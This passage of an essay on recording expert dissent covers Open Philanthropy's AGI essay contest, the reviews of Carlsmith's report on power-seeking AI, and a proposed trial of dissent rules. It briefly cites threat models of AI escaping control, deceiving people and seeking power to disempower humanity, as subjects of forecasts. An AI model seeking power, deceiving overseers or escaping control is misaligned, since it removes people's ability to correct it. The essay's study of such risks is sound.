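Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes: two of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000. The topics were the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. A panel of Open Philanthropy employees judged how much each essay informed their thinking. An essay could win by changing a judge's estimate, making a judge more or less certain, or clarifying an important concept.

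The organisers kept the judges' names secret so that entrants could not tailor their entries to one judge's opinions. They did publish the range of the judges' estimates, which ran from about 10% to 45% for the chance of AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for the chance of catastrophe. But all the judges worked for the organisation whose views the contest was supposed to test, and there was no outside panel to hear appeals.

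The results suggest that the judges were at least willing to reward sceptics. One of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing that interest rates showed financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to an essay by Quintin Pope that attacked an argument, based on human evolution, that AI is likely to escape its developers' control suddenly. A second-prize essay put the probability of one much-discussed form of AI deception below 1%.

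But Open Philanthropy did not report a revised estimate when it announced the winners. It warned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. A prize for well-argued dissent is worth having, but it doesn't show that the judges changed their minds. They could have shown whether they did by recording their probabilities before and after reading each essay and publishing the averages, which would still have protected their anonymity.

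### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy had already paid for criticism in a more traditional way. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, who worked there, wrote a report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI that plans and acts on goals | 65% |
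| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. This format makes a dissent more useful because a reviewer can identify the step that causes the disagreement. Someone who accepted every estimate except the fifth, and put that one at 10%, would reach about 1.3%. But a long chain tends to produce a low number, as in the five-step example earlier. It can also leave out other routes to the same disaster.

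Open Philanthropy asked for reviews from philosophers, AI safety researchers and others, and Carlsmith published them in December 2021. The reviewers' estimates of the risk ranged from far below 0.001% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 75% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, put it at 65%. Most of the other estimates were below Carlsmith's 5%. This range suggests that Open Philanthropy wasn't looking only for reassurance or only for alarm.

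In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. This moved it further from most of the reviewers' estimates, so it can hardly have been just a response to the balance of their opinions. Good Judgment later put the same questions to a group of superforecasters, whose median estimate of the catastrophe was about 1%, and Carlsmith published that result too. Open Philanthropy, as an organisation, did not issue a revised estimate with either set of reviews.

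Publishing the reviews in full partly answers the objection that the funder picked its own critics, because readers can see who took part and judge the arguments. But they still can't tell what a different group would have written. Opinions were so far apart that inviting three more philosophers or three more safety researchers could have changed the apparent balance considerably. A funder could reduce its influence by letting known critics nominate some of the reviewers, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when it lets a dissenting employee propose candidates for the panel that will hear the case.

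## Does recording dissent improve a report or only its reputation?

A cynic could conclude from cases like Open Philanthropy's that inviting criticism makes an organisation look open-minded without making it any more accurate.

### The case that dissent is only for show

The cynic starts from the claim that organisations adopt procedures because others expect them to. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that an organisation gains legitimacy and a better chance of survival by adopting accepted practices, "independent of the immediate efficacy of the acquired practices and procedures". Using a recognised technique shows that managers are responsible and protects them from a charge of negligence. But the practice may get in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps the procedure on paper while its staff go on deciding as they did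 before. It also avoids inspecting the results too closely.

The UN's AI panel already faces conflicting expectations about dissent. Tucker and colleagues want it to make its disagreements visible and its members to publish their interests, citing the practice of the European Medicines Agency and the World Health Organization. Adopting such rules would satisfy these critics whether or not the panel's findings improved. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, instead describe the panel as a mechanism for reaching consensus, which they see as a stable foundation for policy. The easiest way to please both groups would be to print a few dissents that don't affect the main findings.

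The cynic's second premise is that people accept a decision more readily when they have had a say in it. The third is that a report can print a dissent without changing its estimate. Some bodies print very few dissents. Hulme reports in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that members of the climate panel rarely use their right to have a minority view recorded in its summaries for policymakers.

Dissent can improve accuracy even if all three premises are true. Meyer and Rowan's theory explains why a procedure might spread without working, which is a reason not to treat its popularity as evidence that it works, but the theory doesn't show that any particular procedure fails. The third premise also doesn't account for what happens before publication. Authors who know that a colleague may publish an objection have a reason to fix the problem first, and the dissent then improves the report without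 appearing in it. They could also make the wording so vague that nobody can object.

Readers can learn something from a dissent even if the estimate stays the same, and they can also learn from the absence of one if members have a right to record their disagreement. Suppose at least one member disagrees with half of a body's findings. If the body never publishes dissent, a reader who knows this has to assume a 50% chance that any given finding was disputed. If members can record dissent and do so for 80% of disputed findings, a finding with no recorded dissent has only about a 17% chance of having been disputed.

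### Having a say

Psychologists have studied the second premise since the 1970s, when John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found that people considered a legal procedure fairer if the two sides controlled the presentation of evidence. Self-interest could be part of the explanation, since people who can speak may expect a better result.

In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), an experimenter set students a target for a work task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some could give it only afterwards, when they knew it would make no difference, and a third group had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no say.

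This is the best experimental support for the cynical view. An assessment body could invite objections after settling its estimate, and the objectors might still feel fairly treated. In a 2005 review, the psychologist Robert MacCoun called procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" because a chance to speak can placate people who ought to keep complaining.

But an empty hearing can placate people only so far. In experiments that Robert Folger and colleagues published in 1979, when people received an unfair outcome and learned that a peer also thought it unfair, those who had voiced an opinion could react worse than those who had been given no say. Dissenting forecasters usually have such peers. A sceptic on a panel of concerned forecasters can find hundreds of people online who agree that the panel ignored a good argument.

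These experiments are about the person who speaks. A published dissent has a much larger audience of people who took no part in the assessment, and their sense of fairness may depend on whether someone who shares their view did.

### What forced agreement hides

Many scholars think expert bodies should worry more about false agreement than about too much dissent. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, Beatty (2006) studied scientists who had to set a maximum acceptable dose of radiation and weighed the advantages of consensus against those of reporting their disagreement. In passages quoted in the blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement*, Beatty gives two reasons why experts might hide a dispute. They may think the public is better off hearing one voice, as children supposedly are when their parents settle their differences in private. They may also fear that open disagreement will make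 people doubt their competence. Experts with a good track record can point to it as evidence of their competence, so those without one, such as forecasters of an AI catastrophe, have the most to gain from hiding their disputes.

The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore argued in 2010 that requiring consensus can produce agreement too early, because members want to protect the group's authority. Fuerstein (2014), in *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct*, cites them on why complete agreement among scientists arouses suspicion. Agreement is evidence of truth only if people reached it by responding to the evidence, rather than by adjusting their claims to present a united front. Fuerstein contrasts this with choosing which side of the road to drive on, where agreement is valuable whichever side people choose. An AI panel needs this kind of agreement about what counts as a catastrophe,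 but not about how likely one is.

A few dissenters can make a finding more convincing. Suppose a reader thinks a panel of 20 is equally likely to be independent or deferential. On an independent panel, each member separately judges a finding correctly 90% of the time. On a deferential panel, everyone follows the chair, who is right 70% of the time. If all 20 members endorse a finding, the reader should suspect deference, and a reader who began with even odds that the finding is true should raise them only to about 2.7 to 1. If 18 endorse it and two reject it, the panel must be independent, and the finding is almost certainly true. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén examines the same question for climate science, where around 97% of scientists accept that humans are partly responsible for recent warming. But an organisation that understood this example could recruit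 two harmless dissenters to make its panel look independent.

The climate panel's 2007 assessment shows what consensus can leave out. Its summary projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues objected that such figures become fixed in policymakers' minds while more extreme possibilities disappear. According to extracts in Grist, the range excluded rapid changes in the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, although the summary acknowledged that ice could contribute more. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. The upper limit was lower than in the previous assessment, so a reader might have thought that scientists had become more confident, when new observations had shown that their models of the ice were inadequate.

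Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested asking experts for their own estimates where the models failed, and perhaps having competing teams write short reports. They also recalled that ozone assessments had played down chemical reactions that most researchers discounted, until the Antarctic ozone hole, discovered in 1985, showed how much the models had left out. *A closer look at the IPCC report*, a 2008 letter to *Science*, called several of their statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. A panel on AI could repeat the alleged mistake if it agreed on harms that have already occurred and left out loss of control because its members couldn't agree on it.

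Stirling (2010) argues in *Keep it complex* that experts should routinely give policymakers several interpretations, each with its assumptions. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, but results across the studies differed by several orders of magnitude and could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. A government that commissioned only one study would have received a clear answer that depended on which study it commissioned.

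Hulme cites an experiment that found something similar when everyone had the same evidence. In a study published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of analysts the same dataset and asked whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

When Stirling mapped how different advisers assessed genetically modified crops, the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, liked having the alternatives laid out. Civil servants had said that results in this form would be "absolutely no use", and officials often assume that ministers want a single answer. Stirling later served on a British scientific review of these crops that published its members' differing views in 2003. Supporters and critics of the technology worked together more easily because neither side had to win. But the minutes recorded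 covert attempts to damage Stirling's career, so a procedure that welcomes disagreement may not protect the people who disagree. This account rests on the recollections of one participant, Stirling, who admits that the approach is not a panacea.

*Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* describes the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk's proposal that expert bodies publish dissenting opinions, as the US Supreme Court does. Useful advice usually contains value judgments, and a dissent can help readers notice them. For example, a dissenter might agree with a panel that the chance of catastrophe is 1% but object to calling it "low".

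### Dissent that does harm

Some dissent makes public knowledge worse. Tobacco companies paid for research that questioned the link between smoking and cancer, and oil companies helped cast doubt on climate science. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, argue that such dissent can slow science by forcing researchers to answer the same bad objections repeatedly and by making them afraid to study a subject or state their conclusions firmly. In 2005, after critics attacked a well-known reconstruction of past temperatures, a US congressman demanded that the climatologist Michael Mann hand over computer code, lists of funding sources and a detailed history of the research.

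Biddle and Leuschner propose four conditions that together are enough to identify harmful dissent:

- Wrongly rejecting the accepted hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
- It avoids false alarms, which are costly to producers, by accepting a greater risk of missing real dangers to the public.
- The costs of the two kinds of mistake fall largely on different people.

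Their clearest example is the chemical bisphenol A. About 90% of government-funded low-dose studies linked it to harmful effects, while none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry-funded studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, which bisphenol A resembles. Toxicologists had an explicit standard against choosing animals this way.

The conditions are harder to apply to AI. Forecasters have few established standards for estimating the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, so it is hard to show that a dissenter has violated one. The third condition also covers dissent in only one direction. It could apply to an AI company that paid for reassuring research, but not to a campaigner who exaggerated the danger, even if the exaggeration delayed a useful medical technology. Biddle and Leuschner offer sufficient conditions, not necessary ones, so they can accept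 that other kinds of dissent are harmful. An assessment body that used only their list would still scrutinise sceptics more than concerned forecasters.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt*, argue that the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed and that the usual remedies could make matters worse. The philosopher Boaz Miller proposes three other conditions for identifying it: the dissent arises from a politically illegitimate process, it distributes the risks of error unjustly, and it demands an amount of evidence outside the accepted range. These seem no easier to apply, because people who disagree about AI also disagree about which risks are unjust and how much evidence is enough. In *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent*, Leuschner accepts that people may wrongly disqualify honest dissenters, but argues that somebody still has to expose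 manufactured dissent.

An assessment body can do most of this without deciding whose dissent is legitimate. It can disclose who funded and who chose each dissenter, which would have told readers a lot about the US Energy Department's Climate Working Group. It can answer an objection once and cite that answer if someone raises it again without new evidence. It can also limit formal standing to its own members, so that a lobby group can't demand endless replies. Recording dissent in a footnote doesn't delay the report, as a veto or an inquiry would.

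### How readers react to visible disagreement

Hulme points out that many defenders and critics of the climate panel assume that properly conducted science ends in unanimity. Anyone who believes this will think a single dissenter is enough to discredit a finding. Experiments suggest that visible disagreement does reduce a finding's credibility, though the size of the effect varies greatly.

In a 2014 survey experiment with about 1,000 Americans, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policy. Research on the opposite message gives a better idea of the size of such effects. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments that told people about a scientific consensus on climate change, genetically modified food or vaccines. The message raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree by 0.55 standard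 deviations, enough to take an average person to about the 71st percentile of those who had not seen it. It moved people's own beliefs about the facts by only 0.12 standard deviations, or to about the 55th percentile. If dissent has effects of a similar size in the other direction, a minority report would noticeably change what readers think experts believe, but have much less effect on what readers themselves believe.

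A report that prints a page from the majority beside a page from a lone dissenter could mislead readers about how much the experts agree. Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how many economists on a panel had taken each side of various questions. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing the questions on which nearly everyone agreed from the ones that divided the panel, even though they had seen the numbers.

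Readers seem to react better to a numerical range than to open disagreement among experts. In five experiments with 5,780 people, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that adding a numerical range to a figure only slightly reduced trust in the figure and its source. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed research on scientific uncertainty and concluded that disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects on audiences, whereas quantified error ranges had neutral or positive effects. A panel assessing AI risk may therefore lose less trust by publishing the spread of its members' probabilities than by publishing two opposing conclusions, although both would describe the same disagreement.

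Dissent might increase acceptance where people expect it. In *Perceptions of a Polarized Court* (2018), the political scientist Michael Salamone argued that dissent on the US Supreme Court may help secure public support for its rulings. People know that judges vote and that some are outvoted. Readers of scientific reports may have to learn to expect dissent, so the first AI body to publish it regularly could lose more acceptance than later ones.

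None of these experiments was about AI. Many people have firmer opinions about climate change or vaccines than about advanced AI, so they might react more strongly to disagreement about AI risk. Lower trust is also not always a loss, because readers who trust an overconfident panel less after seeing a dissent are better informed.

### Four tests for an existing procedure

An outsider can't see why an organisation adopted a dissent procedure, but can check what happened to the dissents.

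| Question | Sign that dissent affects the work | Sign that it is for show |
|---|---|---|
| Did the estimate move? | The body publishes dated estimates from before and after the dissent, with reasons for any change | The body publishes only its final estimate |
| Did the dissent receive an answer? | The reply addresses the dissenter's best evidence and names an observation that would change the estimate | The body thanks the dissenter or does not reply |
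| Did anyone score it later? | Both sides forecast related near-term questions, and the body publishes both scores | Nobody returns to the dissent |
| Who chose the dissenters? | They had their seats before anyone knew their view, or known critics nominated them | Leaders picked them for their conclusions, or to be harmless |

The two notes on the "Differing views" page of the interim AI safety report pass only the last test, because Ireland, not the chair, nominated the person who wrote them. The UN panel's phrase "broad consensus" contains nothing an outsider can test.

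A body that leaves its estimate unchanged after one dissent may be right. Its response to a long series of dissents is more informative. If each of 30 dissents independently had a 10% chance of justifying a change, there would be only a 4% chance that none of them did. A body that had received 30 serious objections and never changed its estimate would need to explain why. Changing an estimate doesn't prove that it improved, however, since a panel can give in to a persistent colleague who is wrong.

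Later scoring is the most informative of the four tests. Under Meyer and Rowan's theory, an organisation will avoid evaluating a procedure it keeps for appearances, because a bad result would threaten the legitimacy the procedure provides. A body that commits in advance to publishing both sides' scores takes a risk that a body recording dissent only for appearances would have no reason to take.

### A randomised trial

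These tests can expose an empty procedure, but they can't show that dissent made an estimate more accurate. That requires comparing similar panels. An organiser could recruit sceptical and concerned forecasters, form mixed panels of five, and randomly assign each panel to one of three rules.

Under the first rule, the panel discusses each question and publishes one probability, with no record of disagreement. Under the second, members can publish a dissent, but only after the estimate is final. Under the third, members can submit a dissent to a draft estimate, and the majority must answer it in writing before finalizing the estimate. The second rule puts members in the same position as the students who spoke when it was too late. It can make the panel look fairer, but it can't make the estimate more accurate if members learn of the rule only after they have finished. All the panels should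 spend the same amount of time on each question, so that the third group doesn't do better merely by working longer.

Every member would first give a private forecast. The panels would then answer about 40 questions that resolve within a year, such as whether a model will reach a certain score, whether a regulator will fine an AI company, or whether a developer will report a serious security breach. The main result would be each panel's Brier score compared with the score of its members' average private forecast.

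The number of panels depends on how much they vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*d*)² panels under each rule,

where *d* is the difference in average scores and *s* is the standard deviation between panels. A useful *d* would be 0.01, roughly what extremised log-odds gained over a simple mean on the Metaculus questions described earlier. If *s* were 0.03, the trial would need about 142 panels under each rule. Comparing each panel with its own members' private forecasts removes differences in skill, and if this reduced *s* to 0.015, 36 panels would be enough. The whole trial would then need 108 panels and 540 people.

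The questions should not all depend on the pace of AI progress, or an unexpectedly fast year would favour any rule that gave more influence to concerned forecasters. The organiser should include some questions on which concerned forecasters expect the higher number and some on which the other side does, and repeat the trial the following year.

A second stage would test the effect on readers. The organiser would randomly assign each reader the reports from one group of panels, then ask whether the process was fair, whether a government should act on the estimate, and what probability the reader would give. Scoring the readers' forecasts would show whether a printed dissent had informed them.

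| Result, compared with panels that record no dissent | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Panels that must answer dissent have lower Brier scores | The procedure improves the estimate |
| Panels score the same, but their readers forecast better | The published dissent informs readers |
| Neither panels nor readers forecast better, but readers rate the process as fairer | The procedure improves only the report's reputation |
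| Neither panels nor readers forecast better, and readers trust the report less | The procedure has a cost and no visible benefit |

The organiser should report these results separately for readers who began sceptical and those who began concerned. If late dissents that couldn't affect the estimate raised trust as much as dissents that the majority had to answer, the cynic would be right that recording dissent can win readers' trust without improving the estimate, even if the answered dissents had made the panels more accurate.

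A one-off trial, like the laboratory experiments on dissent, would probably underestimate the harm from conflict. Keeping the same panels together for a year would show whether members continue to use their right to dissent after they learn how it affects their relations with colleagues.
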